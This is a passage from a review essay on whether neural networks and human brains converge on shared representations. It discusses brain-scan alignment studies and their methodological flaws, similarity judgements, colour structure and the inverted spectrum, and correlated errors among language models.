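Kamitani tested more specifically whether a brain and a model change in corresponding ways from one picture to another. If two pictures differ in whether they show something living, a researcher can estimate the resulting change in the model directly, or estimate the change in the brain and translate it into the model's space. The two estimates match if both systems preserve the distinction. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is chance, the best of the six distinctions in the main test was between animate and inanimate things, which scored 0.39 for five people and three vision networks. The next best scored 0.52.

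These results fit the coarse agreement other researchers found between vision and language models. Kamitani's test also needs a third system to define each change, and that system was always another network, such as CLIP. The test can therefore show that a brain and a model both preserve a difference that CLIP represents. Whether that difference is between living and non-living things, or between typical pictures and descriptions of those things, depends on what CLIP's states are about.

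### Language models and the listening brain

If networks approach a representation of the real world as they improve, and brains represent that world too, then better networks should resemble brains more. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tests this by reviewing 25 fMRI studies published between 2023 and 2025. It examines whether three of the factors that should drive convergence (greater size and capability, more varied tasks and more modalities) also predict agreement with the brain.

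The evidence was most consistent for training on several modalities and mixed for task variety. One group reported that training models to follow instructions improved brain scores by 6 per cent on average, while another found no benefit among models of equal size.

The evidence on size and capability is also mixed. Antonello and colleagues found that brain scores rise with the logarithm of model size. But larger models have longer vectors, which give a regression more predictors. When Lin and colleagues controlled for vector length by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, scored nearly as high as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies generally support the platonic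 hypothesis, though not uniformly, but this seems to overstate the support from the evidence on size and capability.

Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, found that larger language models were more similar to brain recordings, whether compared using regression, RSA or a rotation. The recordings were fMRI scans of eight people reading from a Harry Potter book and 19 people listening to stories. With the best models, the word a person was reading was among the ten nearest of 1,291 candidates about a quarter of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for simple word vectors and less than 1 per cent by chance.

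*Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* (Goldstein, Grinstein-Dabush and colleagues, 2024) used much more precise recordings from fewer people. Three patients with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast while 81 electrodes recorded from the inferior frontal gyrus, an area involved in language. For one occurrence of each of 1,100 different words, the researchers recorded the pattern across the electrodes and GPT-2's vector, compressed to 50 numbers. They fitted a linear map on 990 words and used it to predict the brain's responses to the other 110.

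The predictions correlated with the actual responses, most strongly about 200 milliseconds after a word began. There was no such correlation in a neighbouring area that controls movement. A map might make good predictions by treating a new word as a copy of a similar one, for example by predicting the response to "monkey" from the response to "baboon". To check, the researchers replaced each new word's vector with that of the most similar word in the fitting set, and the predictions got significantly worse. With GloVe vectors, predictions were weaker overall and the replacement made no significant difference.

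In the other direction, a network that converted brain responses into GPT-2 vectors distinguished new words with a score of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agreement is therefore above chance but far from complete. A linear map can also succeed even if the brain and GPT-2 place words at different relative distances.

Goldstein and colleagues explain the agreement by how GPT-2 and people learn language, without appealing to a shared model of reality. GPT-2 learns from how people use words, and if people learn language from other speakers, the two should end up with similar representations. On this account, both have learned the statistics of speech, and their agreement is no evidence that either has captured the things speech is about.

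### Sentence length, position and slow signals

Several researchers doubt that high brain scores for language models reflect language at all. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the three datasets behind an influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues. In one of them, GPT2-XL had appeared to account for all the brain activity that any model could explain.

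Feghhi and colleagues first examined how researchers had divided the data. In the main dataset, people read short passages of three or four sentences, and the scanner took one image after each sentence. Brain signals drift slowly, so images from the same passage resemble one another regardless of what the sentences mean. Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both sets. A regression could then score well using only information about which passage a sentence came from. Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that encoded only how close together in time the sentences were read, and these features predicted the brain recordings better than GPT2-XL did.

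When they kept whole passages together, GPT2-XL explained only 3 to 4 per cent of the variation in the recordings. They then asked how much of this simpler features could also explain, in the two experiments that make up the dataset:

| Features, added one at a time | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| Fixed vectors for each word | 81% | 90% |
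| Vectors for each sense of a word | 86% | 93% |
| Sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Length and position alone accounted for nearly everything that an untrained GPT2-XL could explain. This undermines the idea that the design of these models makes them brain-like before training. In a second dataset, recorded with electrodes, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82 per cent of the trained model's contribution. In the third dataset, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

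The table still leaves some evidence for shared content, because fixed word vectors add 42 percentage points in the first experiment and 29 in the second, and these vectors record which words have related meanings. The analysis does remove most of the evidence that brains and language models combine words in similar ways. The shared structure that remains is mostly about which words are alike. Co-occurrence counts can supply it, since GloVe vectors, which are built from those counts, worked about as well as the others.

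Hadidi, Feghhi and Song extended the criticism to more models, methods and datasets in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. They conclude that splitting the data randomly has contributed to "influential but spurious" findings, and that the rate at which words arrive and their position are together competitive with trained language models at predicting brain recordings.

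The Harry Potter results may have a related problem. Li and colleagues smoothed each word's brain response over the surrounding seconds and divided their data by word rather than by time, so neighbouring words with overlapping signals could be split between the training and test data. Goldstein and colleagues largely avoided this by testing on continuous stretches of the podcast.

In *Open reviews* (2025), a reviewer accepts that the flaw exists but places it in "a particular thread of papers", and Hadidi and colleagues say that many studies avoid it. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that datasets with more recordings per person might reveal a larger gap between language models and simple features. In a study reviewed by López-Cardona and colleagues, Merlin and Toneva found that some agreement between models and brain recordings remained in language areas after they controlled for information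 about individual words and for how well the models predicted the next word.

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) answers the objection that the correlations between models and brain recordings might be an artifact of long vectors. The correlations survived when Parra reduced the number of dimensions, and they were specific to models that had learned from human language. If these results hold, the method of measurement can't fully explain the correlations. But they make human language the likely source of the agreement, as Goldstein and colleagues also suppose.

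*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* trained language models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their skill at predicting text. On more than 200 language tasks, these models did substantially worse than matched models that still resembled the brain. A model therefore uses whatever makes it brain-like. That could still include quite simple information, such as word meanings or word positions, since a model that lost track of these would presumably also do worse on the tasks.

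### Whether a high score identifies the right model

A good method of comparison should identify the right model when it is among the candidates. Nobody knows the right model of the brain, but researchers can test a method by replacing the brain with a network whose design they know. Han, Poggio and Cheung did this in 2023 for regression and CKA, and found that success at identifying the known network varied a good deal and depended on factors unrelated to its design, such as the choice of images. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* describes a similar test with 20 vision models and artificial responses in place of human judgements, and concludes that the best-fitting model can be the wrong one.

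Supporters of universal convergence often cite the observation that networks of very different designs predict the brain about equally well. This may be because the networks have converged, but a regression flexible enough to fit any of them would produce the same result. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that flexible mappings can hide important differences, and note that networks which predict responses to natural scenes well can fail on synthetic images.

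Vision researchers have an independent way to check a mapping between a network and the brain, because they know the approximate order in which visual areas process an image and can see whether the network's layers match it. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that no such reference exists for language, so there is no agreed standard for a successful mapping. *Back to the Feature* criticizes reducing agreement between a model and brain recordings to a single number, and instead examines which dimensions of a language model's vectors contribute to that agreement.

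In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues found a more basic difference between networks and people. They started from a natural image or sound and generated a new one that produced almost the same activations in a chosen layer of a network. When they used late layers, people often couldn't recognise the generated version at all, and other networks often failed too. Training networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs made the generated versions easier for people to recognise, but didn't eliminate the difference.

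These stimuli matter because they reveal possible contents of a network's states that ordinary photographs cannot. A network's state for "dog" may match a person's on every photograph in a test set and also respond to a pattern that looks like noise to people. Either the state misrepresents the noise as a dog, or it represents some property that dogs and the noise share and that people don't perceive. A high brain score on photographs is compatible with both interpretations.

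### Brains as differently trained witnesses

Agreement between two systems is more convincing when they didn't learn from the same source. Brains seem to be independent of AI models in this way, since they learn through bodies that move, touch and eat, and they need far less text than a language model does. A quirk of one image collection or training method can't explain why a network resembles a brain.

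But human brains also produced the training data. The people who wrote the text and took the photographs belong to the same species, and often the same culture, as the people whose brains researchers record. Someone who has learned about a town only from a resident's letters will describe it much as the resident does. Their agreement shows that the reader understood the letters, not that the letters are accurate. Similarly, a language model that resembles a human brain may have learned how people sort things. Both the world and people's needs and habits could have shaped that sorting.

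Bosch and colleagues develop this into an alternative to the platonic hypothesis, using the idea of an *Umwelt* that Koepke and colleagues applied to vision and language models. On their view, systems agree to the extent that similar constraints shaped them, including their senses, surroundings and goals. A bee sees ultraviolet but not red, and more brain capacity wouldn't give it human representations. Current networks resemble people because they occupy a human *Umwelt*. People took the pictures the networks learn from, named the categories and based some of the networks' design on the visual system.

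The two views make different predictions about systems outside that *Umwelt*. Bosch and colleagues propose training networks on data that is much less human-centered and comparing them with other species. The networks that learned from satellite and cell images are a small step in this direction. Their lower scores fit the *Umwelt* view, but their partial resemblance to the brain suggests that some structure doesn't depend on a human viewpoint.

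Recordings from animals are also better evidence than recordings from people in one respect, because animals do not write captions. Yamins and colleagues' networks predicted the responses of neurons in macaques, whose categories do not come from human language. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which Cichy and colleagues compared responses to 92 pictures of objects and found that MEG recordings from people and single-neuron recordings from macaques had partly the same similarity structure. Shared ancestry could explain that agreement between the two species, but not the agreement between macaques and networks. In both studies, the pictures still came from people.

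The most widely shared units are those that respond to edges at particular angles, which are found in people, mice and many networks. Bosch and colleagues cite the standard explanation that such units encode natural images efficiently. The structure of the visible world explains this agreement much better than human habits do. But Baker and colleagues used these same states to illustrate indeterminacy. Convergence therefore doesn't settle what these states represent, even though they are the best case for convergence on something in the world.

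Brain recordings from different people also share detailed structure. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) matched brains without paired data, much as vec2vec matches text models. For each of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, they learned a vector space in which repeated viewings of a photograph produced similar vectors. They then found rotations between people's spaces using only photographs that the two people had not both seen. On 515 new photographs that everyone had seen, rotated vectors were matched to the right photograph 78 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.2 per cent by chance. Rotations fitted on known pairs reached 88 per cent.

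One person's similarity structure is therefore distinctive enough to locate a particular photograph in another person's, which would be impossible if the structures were nearly symmetric. Translating every brain into the space of a vision model instead gave a figure of at most 48 per cent, and using a language model gave 35 per cent. The methods differ in other ways, but the results suggest that people share detail which the models' spaces don't capture. Similar bodies, surroundings and evolutionary history all predict this, so the agreement among people is weak evidence for any one of them.

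### If brain contents are determinate

Most people would say that when they see a dog, their perception is about the dog and not about a pattern of light or a word. Suppose they are right and some brain state has this determinate content. Brains represent with overlapping patterns of activity, which researchers can describe as points in a space, just as they do for networks. Determinate content must therefore be possible in a system of that kind. An argument that networks lack it because they contain only vectors would also rule it out in brains.

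A match between a network's states and the brain's doesn't by itself show that the two have the same contents. That depends on what makes the brain's contents determinate. If similarity structure alone makes them determinate, then a network with the same structure has the same contents, but the measured agreement is partial and strongest for broad distinctions such as animate versus inanimate. On this view, the brain recordings would also be unnecessary in principle, because the network's own structure would be enough to determine its contents. Li and colleagues recognise the difficulty and discuss Newman's objection that some matching structure can always be found.

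If causes, bodily action or evolutionary history make the contents of brain states determinate, a network doesn't acquire those contents just by matching the brain's structure. Its states might be arranged like the brain's but lack whatever connects a brain state to, say, dogs. The match would then mainly help researchers decide where in the network to look for a state that plays a similar role.

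Another difficulty is that a person's perception of a dog may be determinate even if the activity in each brain area that scanners record is not. Early visual cortex, where people's similarity structures agree most, responds to edges and contrasts that many different objects could produce. Areas that respond to the same concept in different forms are more promising. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Ryskina and colleagues, which found three regions that respond consistently to a concept whether it appears as a sentence, a cloud of related words or a picture. The similarity structure of these regions agreed significantly with that of language models and of models that combine vision and language. A state that responds to all three forms is unlikely to stand for a kind of picture or one particular word.

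Even these regions could respond to whatever dogs, dog pictures and talk of dogs have in common, since the participants never met a dog during the experiment. People clearly distinguish a dog from a picture of one, because they will stroke only the dog. But that difference lies in what the brain state leads them to do, and the participants could not act on it while lying still in a scanner looking at photographs.

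## Comparisons with human similarity judgements and colour experience

Researchers can also compare people with models without needing a brain scanner, by asking both which things are alike. A person's answers depend on all of their processing of a picture, not just activity in one brain area. Colour is an especially useful case because philosophers have long argued over whether the relations among colours could determine what it is like to see each one.

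### Choosing the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The similarity of two objects is measured by how often participants keep them together when they appear with many different third objects. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two models the same 4.7 million trials that 12,340 people had completed. The trials covered 1,854 everyday objects. Gemini Pro Vision received photographs, as the people had, while ChatGPT-3.5 received only names and short definitions.

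Du and colleagues then gave each object *i* a list of weights, *x*ᵢ, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. They adjusted the weights until inner products predicted the choices:

*P*(*i* and *j* stay together) = exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) / [exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) + exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ₖ) + exp(*x*ⱼ·*x*ₖ)]

Each position in the list is a dimension, which researchers name by looking at the objects with the highest weights, giving labels such as "food-related". Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 that earlier work had found in people's choices, so the equal numbers are not evidence of similarity. They found that 31 of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated with some human dimension at more than 0.4. That threshold is lenient, since a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation.

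The shared dimensions mostly concerned broad categories, such as animals, food and vehicles. The human list, which *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) reproduces, also has dimensions for white, red, black and orange. Neither model had one for red or black. ChatGPT-3.5 instead made finer distinctions between categories, such as livestock and wild animals. It lacked colour dimensions partly because it was given definitions of the objects, which rarely include the colour of the one in the photograph. This does not explain why Gemini had no dimension for red or black, since Gemini was given the photographs.

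A model's answers can also match human similarity judgements more closely than its internal vectors do. For Qwen2-VL, which processes pictures and text, similarities based on its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, compared with 0.42 for those based on its vectors. The vectors came from the part of the model that processes images, so later processing may explain the difference. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used internal representations from LLaMA3-70B, a language model, to predict the human choices. The predictions were less accurate than the agreement among people would allow, and they diverged from human judgements on visual dimensions.

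### The same choice for different reasons

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to VGG-16, a vision network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network can't answer questions, so they counted the two pictures with the most similar vectors as the matching pair. Its similarity structure correlated with people's at 0.55. Two experts then labelled the dimensions without knowing which came from people. Most human dimensions concerned what a thing is, while most of the network's concerned how it looks or a mixture of the two.

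Even dimensions that seemed to match differed in detail. The network's "animal" dimension had low values for some pictures of animals and high values for cages and mesh. The network's dimensions had looked coherent under standard checks, such as generating pictures that maximise a dimension, and the difference became clear only when they were compared with people's. In a sizable fraction of cases, the network and the people also made the same choice because of different dimensions, so agreement about the odd one out is weak evidence of shared content. For example, a person may group a zebra with a tiger because both are animals, while a network may group them because both are striped.

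People seem to fall between the two kinds of model. They rely on colour more than ChatGPT-3.5 does, and on appearance in general less than VGG-16 does. Simply making vision networks larger may not bring their similarity structure closer to that of people. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that a network's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well it matched people's similarity judgements, whereas its training data and objective mattered much more.

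### Features that text conveys badly

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests which aspects of a concept a model can learn from text. Xu and colleagues asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 features that people had already rated. Seven features, such as pleasantness and concreteness, are not tied to a particular sense or movement. Six concern the senses, and five concern actions with parts of the body. For each model and feature, they checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

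| Kind of feature | Comparisons with no sign that the model agreed less well |
|---|---|
| Not tied to sense or movement | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounts for all six of the sensory and motor successes. Unlike GPT-3.5, it was trained on images as well as text, and it improved most on features associated with vision in people's ratings. The strength of this association explained 70 per cent of the variation in improvement, compared with 26 per cent for Google's Gemini and its text-only predecessor PaLM. The newer models may have improved for other reasons too, and all four models are now several generations old.

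Models evidently learn more from text about how pleasant flowers are than about how they smell. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis allows for such gaps, but because of them a text model could match people on most features of a concept and still lack the ones that matter most for experience.

### The layout of colours

The CIELAB coordinate system gives each colour a lightness, a position between red and green, and a position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours in it roughly tracks how different they look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared the CIELAB distances between 18 colours with the distances between three text-only models' vectors for the colours' names. When the names appeared in sentences, the best layers of two models, BERT and ELECTRA, had rank correlations with CIELAB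 of 0.23 to 0.26. The agreement was weak but statistically significant, and it came from broad clusters. For example, violet was near purple and pink and far from olive and black.

A linear map from word vectors to colour coordinates did much better, explaining about 75 percentage points more of the variation than a map fitted to shuffled colours. With simple co-occurrence counts, the figure was 70 to 72 points, so word associations are enough for most of this success. Huh and colleagues also avoided linear maps in their own colour study, arguing that such maps distort distances and easily overfit with so few colours.

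The vectors seem to follow word use where it diverges from colour. Abdou and colleagues found worse alignment for colour words that tend to occur in fixed combinations, as "red" does in "red tape". *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro, 2023) tested nearly a million descriptions people had made up for colours, such as "mustard taxi yellow". Alignment fell as the descriptions became more subjective. Given a few examples, though, the models were still good at choosing the right comparative, such as "darker" or "lighter", to relate two descriptions. A model can apparently learn many relations among colour descriptions without its vectors aligning with the colours.

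Huh and colleagues recovered a similar layout from small photographs. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels that were at most four pixels apart and calculated the PMI of each pair of colours. They then arranged the colours in three dimensions so that those with high PMI were close together. The result looked roughly like CIELAB. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface, whose colour changes gradually with the light. Layouts based on language models' vectors for 20 colour words also looked roughly like CIELAB.

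This resemblance is good evidence that pictures and text contain similar information about colour, but the pictures aren't independent of human vision. Camera makers design sensors to suit the human eye, so two surfaces that reflect light differently but look the same to people usually produce nearly the same pixel values. Because Huh and colleagues rotated, scaled and, where necessary, flipped each layout to fit CIELAB, the resemblance can't show whether relations alone distinguish a colour from its mirror image.

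### Matching colours without labels

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, came closer to testing this. In their data, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness had rated how different pairs of colours looked, from a set of 93. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, giving each colour as a code for its amounts of red, green and blue. A program then tried to match the colours in two sets of ratings without labels identifying them. It minimised much the same mismatch between distances as the blind matching of pictures with names, but it could divide a colour among several partners. For comparison, they also calculated distances directly from the codes and from CIELAB.

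| Compared with typical colour vision | Correlation with labels known | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 of 93 |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 of 93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 of 93 |
| Distances between colour codes | 0.60 | 5 of 93 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 of 93 |
| Chance | – | 1 of 93 |

GPT-4 and CIELAB had similar correlations with human judgements, but only GPT-4's similarity structure was close enough to people's to identify individual colours. GPT-3.5's wrong matches tended to be with similar colours. GPT-4 can't simply have compared the numbers in the colour codes, since the distances between those numbers matched only five colours.

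It is less clear where GPT-4 got the structure. It had learned from images as well as text, and the text presumably included much about colour and how people perceive it. Kawakita and colleagues add that the participants and most of the training text probably shared a language and culture. They also tested only GPT-4's ratings, because they had no access to its internal vectors. Du and colleagues' results for Qwen2-VL show that a model's ratings and internal vectors can differ considerably.

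### Inverted colours

Suppose someone has always experienced red things the way other people experience green things, and vice versa, with the colours in between exchanged to match. This person learned to call tomatoes "red" like everyone else. If the exchange preserved every similarity among colours, no similarity judgement could reveal it. Philosophers call this the inverted-spectrum argument, and John Locke gave a version of it in the seventeenth century. If such an inversion is possible, the relations among colour experiences don't determine what each experience is like.

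The argument is strongest if colours have a perfect symmetry. If red, yellow, green and blue were at the corners of a square, exchanging red and green would change none of the distances, as with the squares in the blind-matching problem. Real colours are less regular. On a typical computer display, the most vivid yellow has a CIELAB lightness of about 97 and the most vivid blue about 32, on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Exchanging them would put blue next to white and yellow much closer to black, which would not match how people judge their similarity. Red and green are harder to distinguish by lightness because they can be equally light, so ruling out their exchange requires other irregularities, such as differences in how many shades people can distinguish between neighbouring hues.

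These irregularities depend on which colours exist, not on the coordinate system. Reversing CIELAB's red–green axis leaves all its straight-line distances unchanged, so a small or evenly spaced sample of colours might look symmetric. If Kawakita and colleagues' 93 colours had been symmetric, the program could have found the correct matching only by luck. Its 85 correct matches are therefore good evidence that human colour judgements are asymmetric enough to identify most colours by their relations.

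Structuralists about experience find this promising. They hold that what an experience is like depends on its position in a space of experiences arranged by similarity. Lässig cites work in this tradition by Lyre and by Kleiner and Ludwig, and suggests how it could apply to brains and networks. If the relations among neural states mirror those among experiences, and each position is unique, the structure could determine which experience a state corresponds to without an outside interpreter. This would give representationalists an account of how internal states could have determinate content on their own.

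Lässig also tested a spatial property, which is closer to experience than the identity of a digit. A trained decoder used the relations among a network's input neurons to predict how far each neuron's pixel was from the centre of the image, with an *R*² of up to 0.844. But rotating or reflecting an image doesn't change any pixel's distance from the centre, so the test leaves open whether the relations could distinguish left from right, the spatial counterpart of inverted colours.

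### What the relations are relations among

Other philosophers reply that even a state's unique position in colour space does not determine which property it represents. A state that becomes active for ripe tomatoes might represent their reflectance (the share of light they reflect at each wavelength), the response they produce in human eyes and brains, or the way people use the word "red".

Structure gives some help here. The program could match only seven colours between people with and without colour blindness, which suggests that how people arrange colours depends heavily on their visual system. If their judgements simply tracked similarities in reflectance, both groups should arrange the colours alike. This counts against reflectance as a physicist would measure it, but not against reflectances grouped by their effect on typical human vision. Those groups have the same structure as the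 human responses because the responses define them. Word use might also have nearly the same structure, if people choose colour words according to how things look to them. Word use is the most direct candidate for a text-only model, since the model received only words.

Critics also object that a system could have the right relations without experiencing anything. Someone blind from birth can learn that orange is more like red than like blue, and Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little vision responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. Few would conclude that such a person experiences orange, so matching judgements are not sufficient for colour experience.

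A structuralist can answer that the theory is about relations among experiences, or among the neural states that produce them, not among judgements. A blind person's knowledge of colours may also include far fewer relations than sight provides. This answer is reasonable, but it adds a condition about which states must have the structure, much as strong representationalists require a representation to be of the right kind. We cannot tell from GPT-4's ratings whether it meets that condition, because a system could produce the same ratings from knowledge about colour vision or from something more like colour vision itself.

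## Whether the agreeing models are independent witnesses

GPT-4 may match people's colour judgements because it learned from text about how colours look to people. If so, its ratings are not a separate observation of colour. The same doubt applies when models agree with one another. Their agreement supports a claim about the world only to the extent that they would have disagreed if the claim were false.

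Agreement between models supports a claim only if the models would be less likely to agree were the claim false. Suppose a vision model and a language model both place lighthouses near cliffs. If photographers and writers prefer lighthouses on cliffs, the models might agree with probability 0.9 whether or not most lighthouses stand on cliffs, so their agreement would leave the odds unchanged. Now suppose the models learned from surveys of a whole coast, and would agree with probability 0.9 if most lighthouses stood on cliffs but only 0.3 if they didn't. Their agreement would triple the odds, raising a probability of 50 per cent to 75. Agreement from a second pair of models with equally good surveys of their own would triple the odds again, raising the probability to 90 per cent, but a second pair trained on the first pair's surveys would add almost nothing.

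### Shared human sources

Language models learn from overlapping collections of books, web pages and computer code. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Zeyu Li and colleagues, which found that overlap in data and tasks makes models' representations more similar. Human choices also shape other kinds of data. Ramidi and Scharp point out the limits of ordinary photographs, and add that engineers chose audio sampling rates to suit human hearing and that stereo has two channels because people have two ears.

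They also worry that all the data come from one planet, whose gravity, light and atmosphere influenced every human language. This matters less for this argument, because a structure that holds only on Earth can still be accurate about Earth. The habits of a single species are a bigger problem, since they could make a structure inaccurate about any subject.

Models sometimes agree in ways that the world can hardly explain. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) asked 44 models from more than a dozen laboratories an open question that they had to answer in one word. In four tries, 27 of the models answered "serendipity" at least once. In other languages the models settled on other words, such as "sun" in Russian and Spanish, "peace" in Hebrew and Arabic, and "cat" in Japanese and Polish. No fact makes "serendipity" the right answer in English and "cat"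 the right answer in Japanese, so the agreement most likely comes from the text available in each language.

Agreement can also rise with capability when there is no answer key. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, asked 18 models to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, and compared their choices with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7 of their top 14 sentences, while two readers shared 4.1. Much of this overlap comes from a shared preference for sentences of a certain length or position. On a scale that corrects for this preference, where 0 is chance agreement, two readers scored 0.040, two models from 2024 scored 0.056 and two models from 2026 scored 0.178.

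In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's study, agreement between models rose on a task with no obvious correct answer, which does not fit easily with Huh and colleagues' view that rising agreement is a sign of models approaching reality. The convergence was not wholly arbitrary, since the models' agreement with readers also rose, until it matched the agreement between readers. Nakayashiki and Watanabe think shared training data is an unlikely cause, because models from different countries agreed as well as models from the same country. This is weak evidence, since laboratories in different countries can train on much the same internet text.

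### Networks that have learned nothing

Networks might also agree because they have similar designs. Researchers can measure how much agreement design alone produces by comparing networks whose weights are still random. Usama and Chang did this with 14 language models from eight families in *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026). They gave each model the same 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded its activations at the last token of each problem.

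| Networks compared | CKA | Mutual nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained | 0.612 | 0.435 |

Chance would give a nearest-neighbour score of at most about 0.01. Networks that have learned nothing cannot have captured anything about the world, so a score far above chance is not by itself evidence that two networks have captured something about it.

Usama and Chang go further and conclude that training makes models less alike, and that their remaining similarity comes from shared design and shared data statistics. The untrained baseline doesn't establish this. An untrained network still combines its input tokens, so problems of similar length, format or wording probably get similar vectors in all untrained networks. Training could replace this shared sensitivity to surface features with a partly shared sensitivity to meaning. The similarity score would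 then fall, even though the models would agree about something more interesting. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones would help, because if trained models shared only what their design gave them, they should resemble untrained networks about as much as they resemble one another. The result also seems to depend on the choice of layers, since trained models reached a CKA of 0.944 in their middle layers. And the baseline covers only networks that received the same text, so it doesn't cover comparisons between a vision model and a language model.

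Usama and Chang also examined whether models with similar representations reason alike. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They infer that the models take in a problem in similar ways but solve it in different ways. The drop could instead occur because the last layers prepare the next token, and the models have different vocabularies and phrase answers differently.

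Their comparison of hard and easy problems bears more directly on whether agreement indicates accuracy. CKA was 0.897 on hard problems, which at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on easy ones, which at least ten solved. Pairs of models also had a higher CKA on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). If models agreed because they had represented something correctly, one would expect CKA to be higher on easy problems and on those where the models gave the same answer. However, the higher CKA on hard problems came mainly from science and popular misconceptions. The difference almost vanished for common sense and was reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

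### The same mistakes

Comparing the models' wrong answers tests their independence more directly. If the models became alike only because each came closer to the truth, we would have little reason to expect their remaining mistakes to match.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if models chose at random among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture.

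Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a score that allows for accuracy:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If they are independent, they should give the same answer 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 65.3 per cent of the time. If they agree 75 per cent of the time, their similarity score is (75 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3) = 0.28, where 0 means no more agreement than expected from independent models and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability from different developers and found that more capable models had higher scores.

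It is hard to estimate how often independent models would agree. Jo argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that any claim of excess agreement depends on this baseline and on the choice of models and questions. Some questions have one especially tempting wrong option, which models might choose without having anything else in common. Stronger models get the easy questions right, so their mistakes could be concentrated on questions with a tempting wrong option. The answer key may also be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models chose D on a question whose key lists B, and they may have been right.

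These objections probably don't explain everything. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated chance agreement from other models' errors on the same questions, which accounts for tempting wrong answers. The study also measured how similarly 38 models wrote in reply to unrelated open-ended prompts, by testing how well a program could compress two models' replies together. On all ten groups of benchmarks, pairs that wrote more alike shared more wrong answers, with a modest average correlation of about 0.22. Some shared error therefore depends on which models are paired, not just on the questions.

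Numerical estimates show how little extra models can add. If the errors of *N* estimates all correlate at *ρ*, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent estimates:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the errors of different models correlated at 0.59 when the models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. At that correlation, thirty estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that figure above 1.7. The correlation doesn't show what caused the shared error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among three models from different companies when they forecast events, whereas earlier research found that the figure for people is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

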